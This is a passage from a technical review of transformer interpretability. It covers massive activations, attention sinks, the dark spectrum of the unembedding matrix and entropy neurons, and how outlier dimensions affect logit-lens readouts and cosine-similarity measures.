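The matrix $S_k$ combines the block's three weight matrices. Its eigenvalues are its gains along different directions. They are all modest for an ordinary coordinate, but for a massive coordinate one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ far exceeds the rest, so only the part of $x$ along the matching direction $s$ matters. The last step uses the normalized state's length, which is $\sqrt{d}$.

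The formula explains much of the recorded behavior. A token twice as well aligned with $s$ receives four times the value, so the jump is sudden and rare. Squaring removes the sign of the alignment, so each coordinate always changes with the same sign. The massive coordinates of Llama 2 7B share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together, in the fixed ratio of their eigenvalues.

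Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, dispute that massive coordinates share a preferred direction. They trained a Llama-style model with 1.28 billion parameters and compared the preferred directions of its massive coordinates. The typical absolute cosine between two of them was 0.53, only slightly above the 0.46 for ordinary coordinates. The massive coordinates differed from ordinary ones in having a higher gain, concentrated in one direction for each. However, the reported cosines are averaged over layers, whereas Sun and colleagues describe a shared direction in the few blocks that create or cancel the massive values. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues also count coordinates only five times the median as massive. The nearly fixed ratios between massive values in released models support a common direction in those few blocks, because separate directions would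 let the ratios change from token to token.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) located the jump in Qwen3-4B at layer 7. They found that the normalization before the feed-forward block helps cause it, though they regard the block itself as the main cause. At that layer, the first token's larger coordinates coincide with large normalization gains more than other tokens' do, so its vector is longer when it enters the block. In Llama 2 7B, An and colleagues found that the coordinates with extreme entries in $W_{\text{down}}$ matched those with extreme activations in every case, so a researcher could find candidate coordinates from the weights alone.

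The first token aligns with $s$ because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it whatever the prompt. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary token at the first position in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens developed massive activations there. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data. Periods and line breaks reach a similar state because in many early attention heads these tokens attend mainly to themselves.

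If a researcher feeds a model a single one-token word without a start token, the word occupies the first position, and its middle-layer state almost certainly contains massive activations. After normalization, these states would look nearly identical even for very different words. Placing each word inside a sentence or after a start token avoids most of the problem.

### The link to attention sinks

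Since RMSNorm turns all these tokens into almost the same vector, they produce almost the same *key*, the vector that an attention head compares with the *query* of the attending token. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that, within one head, the keys of affected tokens typically span only one or two dimensions. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this nearly fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so those heads send most of their attention to the affected token, which becomes a sink. Heads whose queries lie elsewhere distribute attention according to the text.

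Other measurements show the same timing and tokens. Sun and colleagues (2024) show that in Llama 2 7B, attention concentrates on the two affected tokens from layer 3 onward, one layer after the jump. Shi and colleagues also found that the attention sink starts in the layer right after the jump. An and colleagues found that more than 95% of activation outliers in Llama 2 7B fell on tokens that were also attention outliers, and that these tokens have comparatively small *value vectors*, which carry the information that attention passes on.

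If a quick look at an attention map shows many heads attending to one token regardless of meaning, the logit lens column for that token may be unreliable. This pattern does not prove that the token has massive activations, because attention sinks can also form without them.

The model's middle blocks also normalize their input, so at an affected token they receive a nearly constant vector with almost none of the token's content. When a lens prints the same words at every such token, its output may misrepresent what the hidden state contains while accurately reflecting how little token-specific content the next block receives. That content remains in the hidden state and becomes visible again after the late blocks cancel the large values.

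### How strongly later layers read these coordinates

A value in the hidden state affects a block only through the weights that multiply it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured those weights in four models they trained, three with the Llama design and one with the Qwen3 design, with between 135 million and 2.56 billion parameters. All four developed massive activations, and the largest in each model ranged from 280 to 3,920. But each model was trained on only 5 billion tokens, far fewer than current released models.

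For an input matrix $A$, write $A_k$ for the column that multiplies coordinate $k$. The *erasure score* of that coordinate is

$$\text{era}_k = \frac{1}{1 + \|A_k\|^2 / \text{mean}_i\,\|A_i\|^2}$$

A column of average size scores 0.5, and a column of zeros, which would prevent the block from reading the coordinate, scores 1. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took each coordinate's highest score over all layers and compared massive with ordinary coordinates using a rank effect, which is 1 if every massive coordinate scores higher than every ordinary one and 0 if neither group tends to score higher. The table also gives the column length that each score implies.

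| Input weights | Erasure score, four models | Column length relative to average | Rank effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention values | 0.70–0.78 | 53–65% | 0.99 or more |
| Attention queries | 0.63–0.66 | 72–77% | 0.96 or more |
| Feed-forward inputs | 0.59–0.66 | 72–83% | 0.99 or more |
| Attention keys | 0.53–0.59 | 83–94% | 0.11–0.31 |

The paper calls this *read-blindness*. The pattern is very consistent, but "blindness" overstates its strength. Even in the layer with the highest score, the value weights read a massive coordinate at more than half the average strength. With a stricter definition of massive, at least 20 times the median, four coordinates remained in the 1.28-billion-parameter model, and their score for value weights rose to 0.86. Their columns are still 40% as long as average, which is a small reduction for a coordinate a thousand times larger than the others. A second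 measure, based on the directions that each matrix shrinks almost to zero, also shows a clear effect for keys.

The differences between the matrices fit the account of attention sinks. A sink needs a distinctive key, and the key weights read the massive coordinates almost normally. A sink should also pass on little, and the value weights read those coordinates least. The small value vectors that An and colleagues recorded in Llama 2 7B suggest that a released model has the same pattern.

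The output weights show no such reduction, and the blocks wrote more to the massive coordinates than to others. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that the values persist because of this asymmetry, since later blocks keep adding to a coordinate whose current value barely affects what they add. In the training run they followed, weak reading by the feed-forward blocks appeared after about 2,300 steps and the strong amplifier after about 4,500, though they note that this order does not prove causation. The argument does not extend to the step-down blocks of released models, which cancel the massive values. After normalization, an affected token's hidden state consists almost entirely of its massive coordinates, so these blocks must be able to read those coordinates to cancel them at the right tokens.

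Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not test a logit lens, so the effect on it has to be inferred. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with the final gain and the unembedding matrix. If these two weight the massive coordinates at normal strength, the coordinates influence the lens's words more than they influence later computation through the model's value and feed-forward weights. The lens may then show information that the later layers partly filter out. If the unembedding matrix also has small weights at these coordinates, the main effect would be a loss of confidence, which follows from the algebra.

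### Measurements that seem to conflict

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, report large differences between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest magnitude reaches about 8,000 in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, it rises gradually and reaches only 30 to 40 in the final layers. They also measured *effective dimensionality*, the number of principal components needed to explain a given share of the variance. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, a single component explains 90% of the variance. Explaining the same share takes 2,051 of 4,096 components in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,279 of 4,096 in OLMo 2 7B.

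The Llama result seems to contradict both papers by Sun and colleagues, which found massive activations in Llama 3 8B. In the 2026 probe, 99.8% of the model's vocabulary produced them when placed at the first position. Li and Subramani used a slightly different version, 3.1 rather than 3, but the discrepancy more likely comes from which tokens each study recorded. Li and Subramani recorded only the nouns, verbs and adjectives they wanted to classify. By default, the tokenizers of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 put a special start token before the text, while those of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 do not. A target word can therefore occupy the first position in those last three models but never in Llama 3. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the results well, because the models whose dimensionality collapsed are the ones without a start token.

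OLMo 2 may be a real exception. It normalizes each block's output before adding it to the hidden state, and a model that Sun and colleagues trained with a similar extra normalization had much smaller extreme values. "30 to 40" could therefore mean that OLMo 2 has no massive activations, while Llama 3.1 has them but they were not recorded.

Ordinary tokens can keep their detail even when the measured dimensionality is one. Suppose that 1% of the recorded words have a value of 8,000 at one coordinate and the rest have a value near zero. The variance of that coordinate is about 630,000. If each of the other 1,535 coordinates has a standard deviation of 5, their variances add up to about 38,000, so the coordinate with the extreme values accounts for 94% of the total. The English data would reach that 1% if only about one sentence in fifteen began with a one-token target word. In the middle layer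 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear classifier still identified grammatical features such as tense and number with 96% accuracy.

Averaging over positions can also make massive activations look like outlier dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that outlier dimensions dominated cosine similarity, recorded values up to 3,000 in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2. In that model, massive activations occur only at the starting token. If one token in a hundred has a value of 3,000 and the others are near zero, the coordinate has a mean of about 30 and a standard deviation of about 300. Either statistic would make it look like an outlier dimension, although its values are ordinary at 99% of tokens. Massive activations and outlier dimensions don't overlap in Llama 2, but they may in GPT-2. Recording the first token separately would show whether they do in any given model.

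Measurements of how the hidden state's norm, or length, grows with depth need the same care. Sun and colleagues (2024) cite an analysis by Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner, who found that the first token's norm in GPT-2 grows much faster than the norms of other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's norm jumps at layer 7 and then stays level through the middle layers. Li and Subramani measured the largest coordinate rather than the norm, but the gradual rise they recorded in Llama 3.1 suggests that the norms of ordinary tokens grow more steadily.

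A single curve of average norm mixes affected and ordinary tokens. In the Llama 2 7B figures used earlier, an affected token has a norm of about 2,970 and an ordinary one about 26. With one affected token, the average norm is about 320 over a ten-token prompt but about 26 over a 4,096-token sequence. Two studies of the same model could therefore report curves that differ twelvefold.

Steady growth in the norms of ordinary tokens does not by itself distort a logit lens, because the final normalization removes length. But this growth means that later updates can be large compared with an early state, so a readout from an early layer can differ from the model's final prediction even at a token with no extreme coordinates.

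## Signals the unembedding matrix barely sees

A massive activation can reorder the words of a readout or only lower its confidence, depending on how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to it. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that in the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 models, the huge vector at the first token lies almost entirely in directions to which the matrix hardly responds.

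### Twenty bands

Cancedda's tool is the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix:

$$W_U = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad \|W_U h\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot h)^2$$

The columns $v_i$ of $V$ are $d$ perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states. When the matrix produces the logits, it multiplies the length of a vector along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$. Cancedda first multiplies the gain of the final normalization into $W_U$, so the decomposition describes the whole output step except the normalization's division.

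Cancedda sorted the directions from largest to smallest singular value and split them into 20 equal bands. In the 13B model, which has 5,120 coordinates, each band holds 256 directions. Cancedda calls the last band *dark*, after dark matter in astrophysics, because it barely affects a vocabulary readout. A *spectral filter* keeps some bands of a vector and deletes the others.

One singular value of the 13B model is far larger than the rest. Its direction closely tracks token frequency, so moving along it raises or lowers common tokens together. The remaining values form a long tail that declines only at the very end.

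The cutoff that defines the dark band is a convention. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, note that the unembedding matrix of Llama 2 70B has full rank, so every direction has some effect on the logits. *HARP* (2025), a hallucination detection method, applies the same decomposition to Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and calls the directions with a singular value of zero the "reasoning subspace". A tiny singular value shows only that a direction has little direct effect on the logits. The model may use that direction for something other than reasoning, or not use it at all.

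### The dark vector at the first token

Cancedda hypothesized that a model might use dark directions to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction. To test this, Cancedda first filtered the output of one feed-forward block at a time in the 13B model, over 405 English prompts with 13,268 tokens, and measured the loss (the average negative log-probability of the actual next token). Filtering the block at layer 0 or layer 3 raised the loss far more than filtering any other. At layer 3, the loss stayed high even when the filter kept 95% of the directions and deleted only the dark band.

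The layer 3 block matters so much because it writes a vector of very large norm, almost entirely dark, at the first token. Like the massive activations, this vector stays in place until the last few layers. Cancedda counts layers from zero, so layer 3 is the fourth layer, where Sun and colleagues later located the jump in massive activations. The layers also match in the 7B model. The dark vector and the massive activations are therefore almost certainly the same thing, described along different axes. In the 70B model, the blocks at layers 2 and 8 build the vector in stages.

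Cancedda swapped the dark band of hidden states between samples, at the same layer and position. The swap does not change the first token's state, which is identical in every sample because the token is always the same start marker and cannot attend to later text. Swapping the dark band at the other tokens caused no marked rise in loss, but deleting it at the first token alone did. Cancedda concluded that the dark band mainly serves to provide an attention sink.

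If so, the model should tolerate the loss of other bands as long as the dark band remains. Deleting bands 15 to 19, a quarter of all directions, after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. That increase is modest for so large a cut, but it lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 24%. The pattern also held for a sample of code and for the two other Llama 2 models.

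### From dark ratio to flattening

Cancedda's *dark ratio* compares the dark part of a hidden state with the rest:

$$r = \frac{\|P h\|}{\|(I-P)\,h\|}$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the dark band. If the dark part of a hidden state contributed nothing directly to the logits, its presence would still flatten the readout under RMSNorm by dividing every logit by $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, but the ranking of tokens would not change.

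A state spread evenly over all directions has a dark ratio of about 0.23 and loses only 3% of its logit size. In the 13B model, the average ratio over all tokens stayed below 0.75 at every layer Cancedda examined, which corresponds to a loss of at most about 20%. If the massive activations in the earlier Llama 2 7B example were entirely dark, the ratio would be about 116.

The dark ratio can also be high for tokens that have no massive activations. Cancedda selected tokens that receive steady attention from much of the later text, which made up about 3% of all token-layer pairs. From around layer 13, their dark ratio rose well above the average. Their states had almost no cosine similarity to the first token's state, so they seem to occupy a different part of the dark band. Cancedda left open whether they are additional sinks. Since massive activations occur only at the starting token in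 this model, a search for extreme coordinates would probably miss these tokens.

A hidden state can align weakly with the rows of the unembedding matrix and still give a confident readout. Wendler and colleagues measured this alignment with *token energy*, which is based on the average squared cosine between a state and the rows, relative to the same average among the rows themselves. At the last token of translation prompts in Llama 2 70B, the square root of token energy stayed near 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30%. The entropy of the logit lens distribution was about 14 bits in the first 40 layers, close to the 15 bits of a uniform distribution, but only 1 to 2 bits in layers 41 to 70.

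A small visible component can be enough to produce a confident prediction, partly because the normalized state is long. According to Wendler and colleagues' figures, its length is about 90, and the average unembedding row has length 1.52. A cosine of 0.1 with a row of that length therefore gives a logit of about 14. If all other logits are near zero, that token receives more than 95% of the probability. Flattening becomes serious only when the visible component is a very small fraction of the state, as it is at a token with massive activations.

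### Whether size can outweigh a small singular value

A long enough dark vector could still change how the vocabulary is ranked. As with a single large coordinate, the content at a token with a dark ratio of 116 determines the ranking only if the dark singular values are less than about a hundredth of the typical ones.

A small leak into the visible directions would have the same effect. At such a token, the visible part of the massive vector would match the content if it made up just 1% of the vector's length. A vector that is "almost wholly dark" could therefore still cause redirection. Cancedda's loss measurements can't settle whether it does, because the complete model erases the vector before the final normalization.

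Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, provide evidence about which words would move. They estimated token frequencies $p$ from a public text collection and computed the hidden state whose logits best fit $\log p$:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i\cdot \log p}{\sigma_i}\,v_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the column of $U$ that corresponds to $v_i$. They then deleted one direction at a time and measured how far the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens moved. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, deleting the directions with the largest and smallest singular values had the largest effect. The logits of rare and randomly chosen tokens moved much less.

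The formula divides by $\sigma_i$, which makes the state large in exactly the dark directions. The unembedding matrix then multiplies by $\sigma_i$, so the singular value cancels. The experiment shows that a sufficiently long dark component would mainly affect common tokens, but not whether recorded hidden states have components that long. Decoding the dark part of a real sink token on its own would answer that.

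Wu and colleagues also propose a correction, EmbedFilter, which keeps only the middle of the spectrum when a model's final states serve as text embeddings. It improved results on MTEB, a large collection of embedding tasks, by up to 14.1%. The filter also removes the top of the spectrum, where Cancedda found the token-frequency direction, so the gain does not show that the dark end was harming the embeddings.

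### Entropy neurons

At ordinary tokens, some models appear to use dark directions to control their confidence. A *neuron* is one entry in the inner layer of a feed-forward block, and it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies last-layer neurons whose vectors are unusually long but barely change any logit directly. Training penalizes large weights, so vectors this long are presumably useful.

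These *entropy neurons* act through the final normalization. Suppose one of them increases the length of a state's dark part from zero to the length of its visible part. Every logit then shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. A token that led its rival by 5 logits now leads by about 3.5, so it goes from being 148 times as probable as the rival to 34 times.

In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop sharply to near zero around the 755th of 768, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the directions after the drop. Cancedda's 5% band would contain 38 directions in this model, about 25 of them before the drop, so it would be too wide if "dark" is supposed to mean nearly invisible.

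To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this both with the LayerNorm denominator recomputed and with it frozen at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, freezing the denominator removed a large part of the effect. Attribution with a frozen scale would therefore miss much of what these neurons do.

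The changing denominator accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may be one reason for the difference. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had lower singular values than an otherwise identical version trained without it, especially among the ten or so smallest.

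Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a 100-token passage followed by an exact repeat. During the repeat, the model can predict nearly every token by copying, so the entropy of its predictions falls. One entropy neuron becomes more active and partly offsets this fall. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, entropy dropped by up to a further 70%. With phrases that recur naturally in web text, the drop was up to 20%. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

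The neuron responds to the output of *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and promote the token that followed it. Forcing the most important of these heads to attend only to the first token cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing that head's output with its average over repeated passages left the activation at about 8, which suggests that the neuron mostly responds to repetition itself and not to the particular words.

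The ratio $r$ of the dark part's length to the visible part's length can thus carry information about the text. Deleting the dark part of a final state before normalizing multiplies the logits by $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which undoes the reduction in confidence. The ranking of tokens hardly changes, but the probabilities become more confident than the model's own. A logit lens applied before the last feed-forward block also lacks this reduction, so on repeated text its predictions may look more certain than the model's actual output.

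The vector at the first token barely varies with the text, so removing it from a copy of the state used only for a readout should lose very little information. Removing it from the running model, however, would damage the attention sink.

Entropy neurons may also do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating them switches a model between answering from its prompt and answering from memory more often than ablating random sets of neurons does. Rescaling the logits alone cannot change which token ranks first, so if the first-ranked answers changed, the neurons must also affect the logits directly. That would fit the 20% or more that normalization left unexplained in the tests by Stolfo and colleagues.

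### Context in the dark band

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) challenge the view that the dark band serves mainly as a sink. They left the first token untouched in every experiment and restored each altered state to its original norm, so neither a damaged sink nor a changed norm can explain their results.

Kuleshova and colleagues tested copying by giving models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. They swapped the dark components between samples over windows of four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell almost to zero when the window started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. As a control, they swapped components from the middle of the spectrum, using enough directions to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, and copying remained largely intact.

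A second test shuffled the dark components among positions within each prompt, at layers 20 to 23. Two sets of questions came with a passage that contradicts real-world facts, and three sets tested factual recall without a passage. The table gives the share of questions on which Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer, or the true answer when there was no passage.

| Questions | Unaltered | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
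|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Cities (recall) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Sports (recall) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Celebrity (recall) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the NQ-Swap score fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Strengthening the dark part, by contrast, made both models follow the passage more often, although in Llama the gain faded when the change was large.

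These results are compatible with Cancedda's swap experiment. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that average loss on ordinary text barely changed for most layer windows. Average loss mostly reflects predictions that don't depend on copying from a distant passage, so a model can lose much of that ability with little change in average loss. Cancedda's initial idea about long-range information may have been partly right, at least for Qwen3-8B.

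This causes a vocabulary readout to omit information more than distort it. A logit lens at a middle layer barely detects information that later layers use to answer from the prompt. Deleting the dark band to restore confidence would not recover that information. Deleting it before a cosine comparison would remove the information from the one kind of readout that might have detected it.

The size of the dark part is also informative here, but only moderately. Kuleshova and colleagues used the dark share of a state's length, $\|Ph\|/\|h\|$, to detect answers unsupported by their source text. Their score is the probability that the detector ranks a random unsupported answer as more suspect than a random supported one, so 0.5 is chance. On a question-answering benchmark, the detector scored 0.77 for Mistral 7B and 0.72 for both Llama 2 7B and 13B. On a summarization benchmark, it scored between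 0.61 and 0.71 for three newer models. Using middle or random directions instead did little better than chance. The detector worked well from the middle layers onward but weakened near the final layer, where hidden states leave the dark band as the model prepares its output.

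## Tests of similarity measures and nearest-neighbour decoding

Small entries in the unembedding matrix can reduce the effect of an extreme coordinate on a logit lens, but cosine similarity gives every coordinate the same weight, so an extreme one can dominate the result. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* reported the first sign of this problem when it found that randomly chosen words have similar representations in GPT-2 by this measure.

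Ethayarajh measured how much a word's hidden state depends on its sentence using *self-similarity*, the average cosine between the word's states in different sentences. To correct for anisotropy, he subtracted the average cosine between random words in the same layer. By this adjusted measure, GPT-2's last layer was almost maximally context-specific, with two uses of a word barely more similar than two random words.

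The subtraction makes that result hard to avoid. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the adjusted score cannot exceed 0.01, because no cosine exceeds 1. A low score could mean that the last layer's hidden states no longer identify the word being processed, or that something unrelated to the words pushes every cosine toward 1.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to a layer's anisotropy, the mean cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens. They averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine, $u_i v_i/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, over 500,000 pairs from a Wikipedia sample. These averages add up to the anisotropy. The four models they tested have 768 coordinates each, so equal contributions would be about 0.13% of the total per coordinate.

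A dimension can contribute a large share of the average cosine and still leave cosines informative, because a dimension with the same large value at every token raises all cosines together and leaves the order of the pairs almost unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the top one, three or five dimensions, recomputed the cosines for the same pairs, and squared the correlation between the old and new values. A result near 1 means that the remaining dimensions already determined which pairs looked similar.

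| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top dimension | Share from top three | Variance explained without top one | Without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 70% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

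In GPT-2, the top dimension accounts for most of the average similarity but little of the variance in similarity, which comes mainly from the next two dimensions. In XLNet and BERT, a single dimension is responsible for both. No single dimension dominates in Word2vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector. Their top dimensions account for 3% and 10% of the average, respectively, and after the top three are removed, the remaining dimensions still explain more than 95% of the variance.

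The published results for removing three dimensions and for removing five agree to three decimal places in every transformer layer, but not in Word2vec or GloVe. One of the two transformer columns may therefore be a copying error. The results for removing a single dimension are enough to establish the effect in BERT and XLNet.

XLNet's last layer shows how one coordinate can do this. The top dimension has a mean of 180, while the other 767 have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. If two unrelated tokens both have the value 180 there and independent values elsewhere, their cosine is about

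$$\frac{180^2}{180^2 + 767 \times 0.77^2} = \frac{32{,}400}{32{,}855} \approx 0.99$$

The measured average is lower, at 0.884, because the coordinate varies between tokens. A token with the value 30 would have a cosine of about 0.81 with a token at 180, and a token with the value 10 would have a cosine of about 0.42 with it. These differences depend on only one of the 768 coordinates.

After removing five dimensions, Timkey and van Schijndel found a mean cosine similarity of at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. They also repeated Ethayarajh's self-similarity test without those dimensions and found that a word's vectors in different sentences were similar at every depth. They conclude that anisotropy is an artifact of a few dimensions, not a property of the whole space. The vectors do share a direction, but this does not show that all the model's information lies in a narrow cone.

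However, some of the apparent loss of word identity with depth may be real. Li and Subramani trained linear classifiers to recover a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" from "walked". In English models, accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell in deeper layers, most steeply in the BERT family. Outlier dimensions probably don't explain the whole decline, because a trained classifier can give an extreme coordinate a small weight.

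### What the dominant dimensions do

If the model relied on the same few dimensions as the cosine, the cosine would still be a fair summary of the model. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured how far the output distribution moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

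$$I(i,\ell) = \text{mean over inputs of } D_{KL}\big(P \,\|\, P_{\,h_{\ell,i}=0}\big)$$

Across 10,000 predictions, removing the dominant dimensions of the last layer barely changed the output of GPT-2 or XLNet. These dimensions often affected the output more than an ordinary dimension did, but far less than their share of the cosine similarity would suggest. This mismatch was smaller in BERT.

Timkey and van Schijndel removed a coordinate by setting its gain and bias to zero in the layer's normalization. The normalization still divided by a scale that included the coordinate's large value, so for the logit lens, the test measures redirection and not flattening. In GPT-2's last layer, the relevant normalization is the one just before the unembedding matrix. Removing the coordinates there had a tiny effect, which implies that the matrix's entries for them hardly distinguish one token from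 another. These coordinates therefore distort cosine similarity in that layer but do little to reorder the tokens in a vocabulary readout.

This result does not extend to massive activations, which other researchers could not set to zero without severe damage to a model.

The high-variance dimensions respond strongly to the first token of the input (position zero) and to full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between tokens at position zero is above 0.99. For tokens at other positions, the average is 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

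The same figures help distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions in GPT-2. Massive activations occur only at the starting token, but the hidden states at other tokens are still very similar to each other, so GPT-2 must also have large shared values at ordinary tokens.

First tokens could still account for much of the variation in cosine. In sequences of 128 tokens, about 1.6% of random pairs contain exactly one first token. If those pairs had cosines 0.4 below the rest, and the rest had a standard deviation of 0.05, the 1.6% would account for about half of the total variance.

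### Four corrections

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four ways to correct the vectors. Below, $x$ is a hidden state, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over a corpus, and $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the states vary most.

| Correction | Formula | Match with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | $x - \mu$ | Better in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
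| Standardization | $(x - \mu)/\sigma$ | Best overall; better everywhere except BERT's early layers |
| Component removal | $(x-\mu) - \sum_{k=1}^{7} \big(p_k\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,p_k$ | Generally better, but still poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
| Ranks | $\text{rank}(x)$ | Better in every layer, though often less than with standardization or component removal |

For each word, Timkey and van Schijndel averaged the hidden states from 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then correlated the models' similarities with human ratings of how similar or related two words are. The ratings covered 4,577 usable word pairs from RG65, WS353, SimLex999 and SimVerb3500.

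Mean subtraction does not remove the distortion caused by a coordinate's high variance. Suppose XLNet's large coordinate has a standard deviation of 60. After centering, one token might have a value of 60 there and another −60. If the rest of each vector is unrelated, their cosine is about −0.89, while two tokens that both have a value of 60 have a cosine of about +0.89. The average cosine over many pairs is near zero, so the space looks isotropic even though one coordinate still determines nearly every comparison.

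When vectors are centered, their average cosine similarity falls close to zero mostly because of arithmetic. Centered vectors add up to zero, so their positive and negative dot products must nearly cancel. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centering lowered the mean cosine similarity of cluster centers in layer 6 of Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002. Centering removes a real bias from distances between clusters, but one cannot tell from the 0.002 figure whether a few coordinates still dominate.

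Standardization also divides by the standard deviation, so every coordinate has the same variance over the corpus. Standardization works less well for coordinates that are extreme at very few tokens. If a coordinate has a huge value at a fraction $q$ of tokens and is near zero elsewhere, its standardized value at the affected tokens is about $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, however large the original was. If one token in 128 is affected, this value is about 11, which matters little among 768 coordinates. If one in 4,096 is affected, it is about 64. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, that would roughly equal the norm of all the other coordinates together, so two affected tokens with otherwise unrelated content would have a cosine of about 0.5.

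How well component removal works depends on how many components the researcher deletes. Deleting seven roughly matched the ratio that Mu and Viswanath had suggested for older word vectors, about one component for every hundred coordinates. In RoBERTa, deleting only the first component worked better than deleting seven. None of the numbers tried significantly helped the last layer of GPT-2.

Ranking needs no corpus because it replaces each value with its rank among the vector's own coordinates. A value of 180 becomes the highest rank. One coordinate can then contribute at most about $3/d$ to the correlation between two vectors, or 0.4% when $d$ is 768, compared with the 97% that the top dimension contributed in XLNet's last layer. The drawback is that ranking also discards the distances between ordinary values.

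After correction, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Earlier studies had reported a sharp drop in the last layers and attributed it to specialization for the training task, but for word similarity, most of the drop came from the similarity measure.

### Tests on newer models

The human-rating results come from small models released in 2018 and 2019. Tests on newer models cover some of the same corrections, but mostly on other tasks.

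*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven sets of sentence pairs. The encoders include Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and models fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors. Parupudi measured the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate and called an encoder crowded if that share was above 1%. The share was 41% in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and 3% in Mistral-7B.

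| Change to the comparison | Nine crowded encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine (correlation with labels) | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Ranks instead of cosine | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Cosine after removing ten principal components | +0.093 | −0.014 |

As a control, Parupudi removed ten random directions instead of the top ten. This shrank the advantage of the best alternative measures over cosine by only 10%, compared with 87% for the top ten, so the advantage comes from the top directions in particular. Removing the top ten from the well-spread encoders lowered their score because those directions held useful information. The crowded encoders still scored far below the well-spread ones after the correction, so extreme directions explain only part of the difference.

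A high average cosine did not by itself predict that another similarity measure would work better. Random sentence pairs have a mean cosine of about 0.70 in E5-large, a fine-tuned encoder, but the top coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance in its embeddings, and no alternative measure gave a useful gain. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower mean cosine, 0.572, yet the best alternative improved its score by 0.067. This supports the distinction Timkey and van Schijndel drew between a large constant and a large variance.

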